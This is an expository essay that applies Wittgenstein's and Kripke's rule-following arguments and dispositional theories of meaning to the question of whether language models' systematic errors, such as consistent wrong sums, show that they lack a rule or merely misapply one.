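# Whether systematic errors by language models show they lack a concept or rule

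## Three ways to read a systematic error

A systematic error is a wrong answer that recurs predictably in a particular kind of case. Large language models make such errors, and researchers disagree about what the errors show. The model may lack the relevant rule or concept, or it may have the rule but apply it badly. Philosophers faced the same problem long before language models existed, when they thought about how a child learns to count.

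The best-known case is in section 143 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher wants a pupil to write the natural numbers and starts by having him copy the series from 0 to 9. If the pupil writes numerals at random, communication stops. If he makes scattered mistakes in the order, this differs from the random case only in how often he goes wrong. But if he copies 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, Wittgenstein writes, we are almost tempted to say that he has "understood wrong".

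The pupil swaps each pair of numerals, so anyone who has watched him write six can guess that 7, 6 comes next. He does what a different instruction would have required, so he seems to have taken the teacher to mean that instruction. Hacker and Schulte's later translation, in the fourth edition of the *Investigations*, has "understood us wrongly", which is closer to the German and treats the error as a failure of communication between teacher and pupil. But Wittgenstein says only that we are *almost* tempted to say the pupil has understood wrongly. He adds that the teacher might wean the pupil from the mistake as from a bad habit, or might accept his way of copying and teach the usual order as a variant of it. These remedies suit different diagnoses, since a habit of the hand need not come from a misunderstanding.

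Wittgenstein also warns that there is no sharp line between what we are inclined to call a random mistake and what we are inclined to call a systematic one. He does not argue the point at length, but some formula fits any finite list of numerals, however scrambled, if the formula can be long enough, and a pupil who swaps pairs may now and then forget to swap. Whether we call his errors systematic depends on how simple a description we insist on and how many exceptions we tolerate. A pattern found afterwards in a batch of wrong answers is therefore weak evidence of a systematic error, and one that predicts the next batch is much better evidence. Success is vague in the same way. In section 145 the pupil writes 0 to 9 to the teacher's satisfaction, which means he gets it right often, not once in a hundred attempts, and no one can say how far he must continue before he has mastered the system.

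In section 185 the pupil has apparently learned to obey orders such as "+2", and the teacher has tested him up to 1000. Told to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil does not see the problem. He thought this was what he was meant to do, and may even protest that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this person naturally takes the order as we would take an instruction to go up in twos as far as 1000, in fours from there to 2000, in sixes over the next thousand, and so on.

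### Rules, concepts and dispositions

A rule, here, is a standard that determines which responses are correct in each case it covers. Similarly, someone who has the concept *blue* has a standard for sorting things. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives the example that "blue" applies correctly to a US postbox and not to a ripe tomato. A disposition is what a person or system would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. A glass that never falls is still disposed to break. Wittgenstein describes such a disposition in section 187, where the teacher insists he already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 should follow 1000. Wittgenstein replies that this means only that the teacher would have said "1002" if asked then.

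Behaviour accords with a rule when it matches what the rule requires. After 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, the continuation 12, 14, 16 accords with "add 2" and 13, 19, 20 does not. Behaviour can accord with a rule without following it. A pupil who copies the right numbers from his neighbour's page produces a series that accords with "add 2", and a falling stone accords with an equation. To follow the rule, the pupil must write what he writes because of the rule, though philosophers have found it very hard to say what "because" means here. Wittgenstein adds in section 202 that thinking one is obeying a rule is not obeying it. Any run of answers also accords with many rules. Up to 1000, the pupil's numbers fit both "add 2" and the odd rule that changes at 1000. Saul Kripke later used cases like this to build a sceptical argument that no fact about a speaker settles which rule he means.

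Some writers define rule-following so strictly that no machine can do it. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and Wittgenstein's philosophy, a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a shared practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. If this is right, even a model that never made a mistake would not be following a rule, so a model's errors would be irrelevant to whether it follows one. To ask what errors show, we need a weaker sense of having a rule, in which a model has a rule if its answers come from a lasting state that would produce what the rule requires across the cases it covers, as long as nothing interferes.

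### What each reading predicts

In that thinner sense, a wrong answer can be read in three ways. It may be an execution failure, where the system has the right rule but fails to carry it out. (A single such failure is a slip.) It may be a misunderstanding, where the system follows a different rule, perhaps without error. Or the system may follow no rule at all, in which case its answers have causes, but it isn't following anything that would make them right or wrong.

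The readings lead to different predictions, and teachers and psychologists have used such differences to test human learners. Suppose the pupil who writes 1, 0, 3, 2 knows the order but slips when copying it. He should then make more errors when copying is harder, such as when he is tired, and fewer when he works slowly or copies a shorter stretch. He should also be able to see what is wrong when he is shown the page afterwards.

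Suppose instead that he thinks his task is to write the larger of each pair first. Slowing down would not change his answers. He makes errors exactly where his rule and ours give different answers, and each error is the answer his rule gives. Where the rules agree he is right, but those right answers are no evidence that he has our rule. Similarly, if Wittgenstein's suggestion about the pupil of section 185 is correct, the pupil's five hundred correct steps up to 1000 are no evidence of which of the two rules he had, and we should expect him to go on in fours as far as 2000 and then write 2006.

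The no-rule reading predicts the least. In the simplest case the errors are scattered, as when the pupil writes numerals at random. But errors can also form a pattern without a rule. If the pupil copies whichever numeral catches his eye, the layout of the page might make this the right-hand one of each pair. The pattern would then shift or disappear if the same series were printed with different spacing, though the task would be the same. The best guide to his next answer would be surface features and resemblance to earlier examples, and he would get answers right for the same sort of reason that he got others wrong.

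Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, gives a reason to take this reading seriously even for the pupil at 1000. On her account, he makes a more basic mistake than misapplying a rule. His continuation doesn't fit what he did before, and we can say so without crediting him with any rule. She argues that most commentators treat him as applying a rule, either ours or a deviant one, but he is still learning what "+2" means, and continuing series is part of how a child comes to grasp such rules. The same point applies to any learner whose training we can describe but whose grasp is in doubt.

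In practice the predictions overlap, because an obstacle may be permanent, and then easing the conditions will not reveal the rule behind it. Wittgenstein remarks in section 193 that when we use a drawing of a machine to work out how its parts will move, we forget that real parts can bend, break off or melt. A machine with a permanently bent lever makes the same wrong movement every time, and its movements alone may not show whether it is a damaged machine of one design or a sound machine of another. Wittgenstein makes a related point about knowledge in section 149. If we think of knowledge as a state of some apparatus, there ought to be two ways to establish that the state is present, examining how the apparatus is built and watching what it does, though only the second is practical with a schoolchild.

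### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish what a speaker knows from what the speaker does. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) called a speaker's knowledge of the language competence and the use of the language in concrete situations performance. Performance depends on competence, but also on other factors such as memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention. One of Chomsky's examples is a sentence that opens with "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" and goes on to call this man a friend. English grammar permits the sentence, but hardly anyone understands it at first hearing, because of limits on memory rather than a gap in the listener's grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) gives the example of a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" but still knows how to conjugate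 "swim". An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, however, lacks the necessary knowledge.

Chomsky's list of things that can spoil performance includes errors, "random or characteristic", in applying one's knowledge. A characteristic error is a systematic one, so in his scheme an error's regularity alone does not count against competence. Someone who infers missing knowledge from a pattern of mistakes needs a further premise. Chomsky also denied that competence is a set of dispositions. He wrote that dispositions to respond may be evidence about the underlying system of rules, but they are not what linguistics studies.

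In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) avoid the dispute over whether a machine can know anything by defining performance and competence without reference to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. A system can have either without the other, just as a student who cheats performs well without competence and an anxious student may fail an exam on material she has mastered. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily doubt a model's good results but take its bad ones at face value. The complaint is reasonable, but judgments of competence now depend heavily on which conditions count as fair. If we call conditions unfair whenever the model fails in them, no failure can count as evidence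 against its competence, so we need an independent reason to think that a given condition interfered.

The everyday word "incompetent" can mislead here. People call a typist incompetent if her pages are full of wrong letters, even if she knows how to spell every word. In Chomsky's sense, she has full competence in spelling but poor performance. Likewise, "the model is incompetent at addition" may mean only that it often gets sums wrong. People can agree on that and still disagree about whether the model has the rule for addition.

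### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often whole words but may be pieces of a word or a few digits. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show that after "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set by training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Unless its developers have connected it to a calculator or other tools, any rule it has for addition must lie in the way the weights turn text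 into probabilities.

Users can ask a model to answer directly or let it first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The model computes each token from the text so far, including its own output, so the steps can hold partial results. Millière and Rathkopf loosely compare a direct answer to mental arithmetic and a chain of thought to working with pen and paper. The same weights can fail at a sum with one method and succeed with the other, so anyone making a claim about what a model would answer has to specify the method.

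### Asking the same question many times

If a language model keeps no memory between conversations, an experimenter can repeatedly ask it the same question under identical conditions, starting from the same text and weights. This is impossible with a pupil, who remembers being asked before. If the model answers "1002" in 97 of 100 runs and "1004" in the other three, those frequencies estimate its disposition to give each answer in that situation. An experimenter with access to the model's probabilities can read off its disposition for the next token without sampling.

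To put a model in exactly "the same starting state", an experimenter has to control the machine as well as the question. Always taking the most likely token removes the randomness in sampling, but a commercial service may still answer the same question differently on different occasions. The main reason, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, is that a server processes many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, describes how a tiny rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

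Asking a model the same question repeatedly also separates steady errors from scattered ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally took at least 30 answers per question from each model, though on two of the multiple-choice tests the worked examples in the prompt also changed between runs. They split the error into bias, the tendency to settle on a particular wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to give different answers on different runs. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. High variance is hard to explain if a model is faithfully following a wrong rule that gives one answer per question. It fits either slips or the absence of any rule.

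Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found many questions at the other extreme. They sampled 20 answers per question and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. Often all the wrong answers to a question were the same. Choosing questions this way favours agreement, because when wrong answers vary, any one of them is unlikely to be more common than the right answer. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how consistent model errors are in general. Shen and Yao also compared direct answers with answers after a chain of thought. When the model Qwen3-8B was wrong at first, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and in 62% on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Both tests are multiple-choice, so some repeats would happen by chance. An error that disappears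 once the model can write out its steps looks more like an execution failure than one that persists. But persistence proves little, because a model can write out steps that only elaborate its first guess.

A model that consistently gets a single question wrong may have learned one false fact, so this alone doesn't count as a systematic error. To find a pattern, an experimenter has to ask different questions of the same kind, including some where the rival rules give different answers. In section 185 of Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations, the teacher had no reason to suspect that the pupil was following a different rule until he asked for the numbers after 1000.

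## Why systematic errors trouble dispositional accounts of meaning

The teacher in Wittgenstein's example can expose the pupil's odd rule by asking for the numbers after 1000. Even if nobody ever asks, something about the pupil should still determine which rule he had. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke set out an argument that nothing does, presenting it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, without committing himself to it. The most widely discussed reply is that a person's dispositions determine which rule she has. Systematic errors are one of the main obstacles to that reply, because a person who reliably gets a sum wrong is disposed to give the wrong answer.

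### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. He has done only finitely many sums, so there is some such limit, and Kripke picked 57 for the sake of the example. Someone now asks Jones for 68 + 57 and he answers 125. A sceptic objects. She accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but suggests that when Jones used "+" in the past he did not mean addition. He meant a function that Kripke calls quus and writes ⊕:

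x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

If she is right, the answer that fits what Jones meant by "+" is 5. All his earlier sums used numbers below 57, where plus and quus give the same results, so his past answers fit both.

The sceptic accepts Jones's memory and his arithmetic. She lets him recall everything he has ever said, done and thought, and asks which part of it made "+" stand for plus rather than some other function. Kripke calls her suggestion that it stood for another function wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false.

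Jones might say that he always understood "+" to work the same way for every number, with no exceptions. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, shows that this doesn't help, because Jones had used the word "exception" only finitely often too. Perhaps he meant something odd by it, and in his sense 5 is no exception. The sceptic can treat any further explanation in the same way, since it also consists of words.

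It would not help if Jones had done this sum before. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, argues that old sums are as open to question as new ones, because the sceptic is asking what Jones meant and his earlier answer shows only what he said. If he meant quus, then his answer of 125 last year was a mistake, but a record of his answers would not show which ones were mistakes.

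### The dispositional reply

Dispositions cover questions that nobody has asked. Jones was already disposed to say 125 before the sum came up, and this looks like the kind of fact the sceptic wanted. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, states the simplest version of the view. A person means plus by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers, she is disposed to reply with their sum when asked to add them. The same pattern works for other words, so to mean horse by "horse" is to be disposed to apply the word to horses. The view attracts philosophers who want to explain meaning in the terms of natural science, because it mentions only questions and responses and assumes no notion of meaning.

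Kripke had three objections to dispositional accounts of meaning. The finitude problem is that nobody has dispositions for all infinitely many sums. The error problem is that people are disposed to make some mistakes. The normativity problem is that a disposition concerns what a person will say, while a rule concerns what she should say.

### Numbers too large to add

Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before the questioner finished reading them out. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers that long. Then Jones's dispositions, as well as his past answers, fit both functions.

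Blackburn replied that ordinary objects have dispositions that go far beyond anything that could happen to them. A brittle glass would break if someone struck it on a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, Jones is disposed to use certain procedures, and the answer he would accept for a sum of huge numbers is the one he would reach by repeating them often enough. Blackburn thinks Jones can have this disposition even though he would never repeat them so often, just as the glass can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would never get there. He thinks that anyone who doubts this is doubting whether we can ever extend a disposition to unobserved cases, which is a general worry about induction.

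In *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), Boghossian took a position fairly close to Blackburn's. He found the finitude objection unconvincing, and pointed out that physicists can say how an ideal gas would behave without knowing everything else that would be true if one existed. By 2015 he had changed his mind. The glass would not have to change to break on Alpha Centauri, but Jones would have to become a different kind of being to add the largest numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that he would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain he would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody takes that to show that Jones could be world champion. Boghossian compares Jones to a Volkswagen Golf, which is not disposed to overtake a Bentley merely because it would do so with a much stronger engine. He allows us to imagine Jones sober, rested and in a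 quiet room, since these conditions don't change Jones's powers. This limit seems right if the aim is to explain what Jones means now, with the brain he has.

The limit is easier to locate in a language model. A model can take in only a certain number of tokens at once, its context window, so nobody can give it a sum directly if the two numbers don't fit in the window. One might reply that the window is only working space. Boghossian considers a similar defence for people, based on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a table of instructions and a tape to write on. The table alone determines which function the machine computes, so on this defence a shortage of tape limits which sums the machine can do but doesn't change the rule. In a model, the weights would correspond to the table and the window to the tape. Boghossian answers that whatever part of a brain holds the rule is also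 physical and will eventually break down, so we still have to say which rule it holds.

The comparison is also too simple for a language model, because the same weights govern how it handles long texts, and they may treat a longer number quite differently from a short one. Kripke complained that he had no idea what he would say if his brain were stuffed with extra matter. Engineers may be able to lengthen a model's context window and test what it does, but by Boghossian's standard they would then be studying the dispositions of an enlarged model, and the new window would also have a limit. This matters little for the question about errors, because the disputed errors occur on numbers that fit easily in the window.

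### The person who never carries

The error problem arises with small numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Smith is systematically disposed not to carry when she adds, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19.

Her method works column by column. Let a and b be the two digits in a column. If a + b is less than 10, she writes a + b. If it is 10 or more, she writes a + b − 10, and either way she passes nothing to the next column. For 19 + 19, the units give 9 + 9 = 18, so she writes 8 and forgets the 1. The tens give 1 + 1 = 2. Her answer is 28, where someone who carried would have 38. The same method gives these results elsewhere:

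| Problem | Sum | Smith's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 34 | 46 | 46 |
| 19 + 19 | 38 | 28 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 15 |
| 50 + 50 | 100 | 0 (she writes 00) |

Her answer is too low by 10 if the digits in the units column add up to 10 or more, by a further 100 if those in the tens column do, and so on. When no column reaches 10, she is right. Two digits add up to less than 10 in 55 of the 100 possible cases, so she agrees with us on about 30% of problems with numbers from 0 to 99, and on about 5% with numbers up to 99,999.

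This function is mathematically sound. It has a definite value for every pair of numbers, and their order doesn't matter. The same operation on binary digits is "exclusive or", which computers use all the time. So Smith's answers fit a rule perfectly. The answer 28 alone would not identify this rule, since a person who drops the carry everywhere except in the leftmost column also gets 28, but answers 115 to 68 + 57.

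According to the simple dispositional theory, Smith means by "+" whichever function gives the answers she is disposed to give. She is disposed to give the answers of the no-carry function, so that is the function she means. That function gives 28 for 19 and 19, so the theory implies that her answer is correct.

This may be right for some people. A child whose teacher had introduced "+" as a game with columns, with no carrying, might mean exactly this function. But suppose Smith learned "+" at school like everyone else. She uses it to work out how many chairs there are in two rooms with 19 in each, and is surprised when she counts 38. It is then natural to say that she was trying to add and made a mistake. The simple theory rules out this description because it defines what she means only by her answers to addition problems. Under that theory, every systematic execution failure counts as a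 misunderstanding.

Occasional errors are less of a problem for dispositional accounts. If a language model answers 38 in 97 runs out of 100, a dispositionalist can rely on the usual answer and treat the other three as noise. This doesn't work for Smith, because his usual answer is wrong.

The problem also arises for ordinary nouns. In 1989, Boghossian described someone who means horse by "horse" but who would also apply the word to certain horsey-looking cows on a dark enough night. If she means whatever she is disposed to call "horse", then she means *horse or cow* by the word, and she is right when she applies it to a cow in the dark. On this account, nobody could ever misapply a word. Wittgenstein had already objected that if whatever seems right to me is right, there is no sense in talking about "right".

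### Why the mistakes cannot simply be left out

A dispositionalist could respond by ignoring Smith's dispositions to make mistakes and letting the others determine what she means, but we cannot identify the mistakes until we know which rule she is trying to follow. Suppose that she occasionally carries, so that she usually answers 28 to 19 + 19 but sometimes answers 38. If we assume that she means addition, the 28s are mistakes, and if we assume that she means the no-carry function, the 38s are. Either way, the answers left after we discard the mistakes fit the rule we assumed. Boghossian argued in 1989 that to avoid this circularity, a dispositionalist has to describe the relevant dispositions without using the notion of meaning or any notion that depends on it.

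A dispositional account might count only the answers people give under good conditions. People add badly when they are tired or drunk, so perhaps Smith means whatever function she computes when she is rested and undisturbed. Kripke rejected this because his subject forgets to carry even when he is well rested and in a pleasant, uncluttered room, so improving the conditions does not remove the error.

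Boghossian agrees with the conclusion but thinks Kripke gave too little argument for it, since there might be undiscovered conditions in which people never add wrongly. His own argument is that such conditions would depend on the kind of creature. Quiet suits human beings, but Jabba the Hutt, the alien from *Star Wars*, might add best with a loud noise in the background and no sleep. If meaning addition were just the disposition to give sums in conditions that are ideal for humans, Jabba could not mean addition, however well he added. Rest and quiet are irrelevant to language models, so fair conditions for a model must be described separately.

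With machines, people usually settle the matter by asking what the designer wanted. Blackburn describes two physically identical calculators. One was meant to add but has a hardware fault, and the other was built to compute the odd function that results. Since their dispositions are the same, the standard by which only the first is faulty must come from outside it. Boghossian takes a simpler case from Stabler, a wire that passes on each electrical pulse it receives and fails after the fifty-seventh. Whether it is a broken device for copying any number of pulses or a sound device for copying up to 57 depends on what counts as normal operation, which the maker of an artefact can decide. Smith has no maker whose intentions could settle the question. A language model has developers, but they did not design a procedure for addition and then build it. Training set the weights, and we cannot infer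 from what the developers hoped for which rule, if any, the model acquired.

Even a non-circular description might not be enough. In *Rule-Following II*, Reiland (2024) reports a further objection from Guardo, who asks why the dispositions that look free of mistakes should determine what someone means when the full set, errors included, is just as real. Reiland suspects that this objection has always given the error problem its force. Jared Warren, among others, has tried to solve the problem by counting only stable answers in normal situations.

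The error problem threatens the claim that meaning plus simply *is* having a certain disposition. Boghossian accepts that it does not defeat a weaker claim, that two people with exactly the same dispositions must mean the same thing, even if no formula specifies what they mean. (He thinks that the finitude problem defeats the weaker claim too.) The weaker claim matters for Smith because her full set of dispositions includes much more than her answers to sums. Blackburn points out that a person may also be disposed to withdraw an answer and substitute another, and he suggests that these dispositions may show which function the person means. Smith's surprise at the 38 chairs is a disposition of this sort.

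### What she will say and what she should say

Kripke thought that even if the other two problems were solved, and some well-chosen disposition matched addition in every case, meaning addition would not consist in having that disposition. If Jones means addition, he *should* answer 125, whether or not he will. By contrast, a fragile glass that fails to break when struck has not made a mistake. Blackburn agrees with Kripke on this point. He thinks dispositions can determine which function a person means, but cannot explain what it is to be faithful to a rule one adopted earlier.

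Boghossian came to doubt the objection. Calling an answer incorrect may only mean that it is not the value of the function in question, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. He adds that a fact can fall under two very different concepts. A utilitarian may hold that an act's goodness consists in its producing the most happiness without holding that "good" means "produces the most happiness", and a dispositionalist could say something similar about meaning. He prefers to argue that Jones is disposed to say 125 partly because he means plus, and since nothing explains itself, his meaning plus cannot be that disposition.

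The thin notion of correctness is enough for deciding what errors show. On this notion, 28 is a mistake if the function Smith means has a different value for 19 and 19, whether or not she has also violated an obligation.

### What makes it true and what shows it

Kripke asks what makes it true that someone means plus, whereas a teacher marking Smith's homework asks whether there is good reason to think that Smith does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic is not asking the teacher's question. The sceptic allows all the evidence from the start and asks what in it could amount to meaning one thing rather than another.

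The teacher doesn't need an answer to Kripke to find out a good deal about Smith, just as people could tell water from other liquids long before they knew that it was H₂O. She can set 68 + 57 and see whether he answers 15, or give him two piles of 19 matchsticks and ask how many there are altogether. Addition and the no-carry rule give different answers to problems that she can set. The functions that cause the finitude problem differ from addition only on problems that nobody can ever check, so she can safely ignore them.

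The teacher may also prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit what she has seen. Simplicity is a poor answer to the sceptic. One reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to Kripke and Crispin Wright, is that Jones knows what he means by "+" without inferring it as the best explanation of his past answers. But the teacher does have to infer what Smith means from her answers, and an experimenter studying a language model is in the same position. Kripke's argument, which also appeared in criticism of model benchmarks in 2026, gives them no reason to stop making such inferences.

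Smith's answers can still count as evidence even if the sceptic is right that there is no fact about what she means. Kripke calls the sceptic's conclusion "insane and intolerable", and the position he develops on Wittgenstein's behalf gives up the search for such a fact and describes when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. Smith's answers must agree with other people's often enough, especially in simple cases, and her wrong answers must not be bizarre. They should look like the usual procedure with a computational mistake in it. By this test 28 is a much better wrong answer than 5, because only one step is missing. It is less clear whether Smith passes overall, because she disagrees with everyone else on about 70% of problems with numbers below 100.

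The circularity that defeats the simple repair also arises in experiments. An experimenter who dismisses a model's wrong answers as noise has assumed that the model has the right rule, while one who takes every pattern of wrong answers to reveal a different rule has in effect assumed the simple dispositional theory. She can avoid both assumptions by setting problems for which the hypotheses predict different answers, as the teacher does with Smith.

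## Dispositional accounts that leave room for mistakes

Smith learned "+" at school but never carries, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her answers to addition problems fix what she means by "+", then 28 is correct. Philosophers have tried to avoid this result while keeping the link between meaning and dispositions. Some count only the answers a person gives under suitable conditions. Others count all her dispositions but give some more weight than others. Still others add something besides her dispositions, such as how natural a function is or how other people correct her.

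### Stable answers in normal situations

Jared Warren developed the first repair in "Killing Kripkenstein's Monster" (2020). ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke presents him.) His account uses three definitions. A situation is *normal* for a person if no external or internal factor is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. For example, she is not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover, and there are no mind-bending chemicals in the air. A disposition to give a response is *general* if she gives it in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind. An answer is *stable*, as Guardo explains the term in "Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster" (2021), if repeated checking tends to produce the same answer.

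The full account, which Lane quotes in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, uses a table with a row for each number n and a column for each number k. The numeral "m" goes in the cell for n and k if it is the person's stable answer to "n + k" in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. The person means by "+" the function that the completed table describes. For sums too long for anyone to finish, Warren fills in the cells from composite dispositions, which consist of the person's dispositions to carry out each step.

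An answer is a mistake if it differs from the entry in the table. *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) quotes Warren's example of a man who forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a long sum. Warren calls this a mistake because the man has a stable, general disposition to carry it in normal situations. Smith has no such disposition. She still writes 28 when she is rested and undisturbed, and she gets 28 again when she checks, so 28 goes in her table. Warren's account explains how someone can slip, but like the simple theory, it implies that Smith means the no-carry function and has answered correctly.

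Warren admits that "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net", so people may still make errors in normal situations. He could say that whatever stops Smith from carrying is one of these factors. Berg asks what would then make Smith's answer an error, and Warren has no obvious reply. If the table determines what she means, no entry in it can be wrong by her own standard, so her answer can be an error only if something other than the table sets that standard.

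Whether a model has a stable answer also depends on how stability is defined. Berg and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy say an answer is stable if the ratio of other answers to it approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. If a language model answers "1002" in 97% of independent runs, about 3% of its answers will differ however many runs we make, so it has no stable answer on this definition. It may well have one on the rechecking definition, because if it repeats the calculation many times and settles on the most common result, more repetitions make it more likely to settle on "1002". The rechecking definition seems better for people too, since most of us slip at a low but fairly constant rate.

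### Where meaning and Warren's dispositions come apart

Suppose Jones stably answers with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he seemingly could mean addition and be answering correctly, or mean some other function and be answering wrongly every time. Warren's description of normal situations would have to rule out the possibility that Jones means any of the infinitely many other functions, and it is hard to see how it could do this without including the condition that Jones means addition.

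Warren could reply that the second possibility does not exist. If to mean addition is to have this disposition, nobody can have the disposition and mean something else, just as nothing can be H₂O without being water. To answer him, his critics need a case in which we have some other reason to think that someone has the disposition without meaning addition, or the reverse.

Berg offers several counterexamples, and the best one adapts an example from Hilary Putnam. A man cannot tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms", even when he is sober and the light is good. On Warren's account, he means *elm or beech* by "elm". Yet he may agree that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. In another version, he calls trees of either kind sometimes "elms" and sometimes "beeches", with no pattern. He then has no general disposition, so the account implies that he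 means nothing by either word. Both results seem wrong. The first version is very close to Smith's case, because the man's error is systematic, persists after rest, and conflicts with other things he would say.

Berg's argument from empty words is weaker, because dispositions cover circumstances that never arise. He argues that nobody can apply "unicorn" to unicorns, since there are none, so dispositional accounts cannot distinguish the meaning of "unicorn" from that of any other empty word. But someone who would call a one-horned horse a "unicorn", and would not call a fire-breathing lizard one, has different dispositions for "unicorn" and "dragon".

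He also argues against the limit definition of stability. His example is a function that works like quus on Jones's prime-numbered attempts at 68 + 57 (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and like plus on the rest. If Jones always answers 125, he departs from this function only on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, with 168 among the first thousand numbers but only 78,498 among the first million. The proportion of answers that don't fit therefore approaches zero for this function, as it does for addition, so the limit alone doesn't determine which one Jones means. Warren could add that Jones means the function with the fewest answers that don't fit.

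Guardo asks why some dispositions rather than others should determine meaning, and this question also applies to Warren. Warren appeals to the conditions in which people usually talk, but that requires a further argument that the usual answers are correct.

Guardo also objects that having a composite disposition is like owning the bricks for a house, which is very different from owning the house. This is a useful warning about language models, because a model might give the right digit and carry for every column when an experimenter asks about one column at a time, and still get the whole sum wrong. Its single-column answers show that it has the parts of the procedure, but not that it would put them together, and it is unclear why the parts should count for more than the answer it actually gives.

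Some philosophers have changed the form of the account to deal with such exceptions. Båve (2019), in *Semantic dispositionalism without exceptions*, uses counterfactual conditionals instead of dispositions to state what it takes to have a concept. He hopes to accommodate people who fail to draw the required inferences because they are confused or drunk or hold an unusual theory.

Lane thinks that all these accounts take some rule-following for granted. Warren's table records replies of "m" to questions about "+", so it assumes that we can already say when two marks are the same sign. Lane argues that this is itself a matter of following a rule. He cites a remark in which Wittgenstein asks how anyone continuing the series 2, 2, 2 knows that the same figure belongs in the next place. Language models are a slightly easier case because a program converts text into numbered tokens before the model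 processes it, so an engineer can say which inputs are the same without asking what the model means by them. Lane could answer that the people who wrote the program relied on their own rule for sorting marks.

### What "normal" could mean for a language model

Warren needs to distinguish interference from the ordinary causes of an answer. People answer differently with and without oxygen, but oxygen does not interfere with their thinking. According to Berg, Warren explains this by pointing out that our cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed in situations that all had oxygen.

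The closest equivalent for a language model is its training. Normal inputs would be text like the training data, and interference would include garbled text, damaged weights and hardware faults. But developers train a model in stages with different targets. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of human-written text, some of which contains wrong sums. A model that continues a page of a child's homework with a typical childish mistake is doing what this stage trained it to do. Later stages reward correct and helpful answers, and by their standard the same output is a failure. Warren's definition doesn't specify which stage to use.

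His word "general" suggests a more practical test. Tiredness makes a person worse at chess and spelling as well as sums. An experimenter could likewise call a condition abnormal for a model only if it lowers the model's performance on many unrelated tasks. The test doesn't mention addition, so it isn't circular, and it gives an independent reason to think that a condition interfered.

However, the test is strict: an obstacle that affects only arithmetic would not count as interference, so a model with such an obstacle would count as following a different rule, as Smith does. The test also does not specify how the model should answer. Many current models write a chain of thought unless prevented, so a direct answer is unusual for them. Requiring one is not necessarily unfair, just as requiring mental arithmetic is not necessarily unfair to a person who usually works on paper.

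### Letting some dispositions outweigh others

Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, accepts that meaning addition is not the same as having some select group of dispositions, but he thinks Kripke was wrong to dismiss dispositions for this reason. People have also misapplied words in the past, and nobody concludes from this that past use has nothing to do with what they meant. Jackman prefers a holistic theory, on which a person means whatever makes the best overall sense of everything she says and is disposed to say. He calls meaning the "center of gravity" of her use. A single disposition can then be mistaken, given what she means, if it conflicts with others that matter more.

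Jackman's example is a person who sees a raccoon far away in poor light and calls it a "cat". She has made a mistake because she has a firmer disposition to call the same animal a "raccoon" when she sees it clearly up close. She would also deny that cats turn into raccoons as she approaches them. Jackman doesn't have to define normal conditions to count this as a mistake, because she is herself disposed to trust the closer look.

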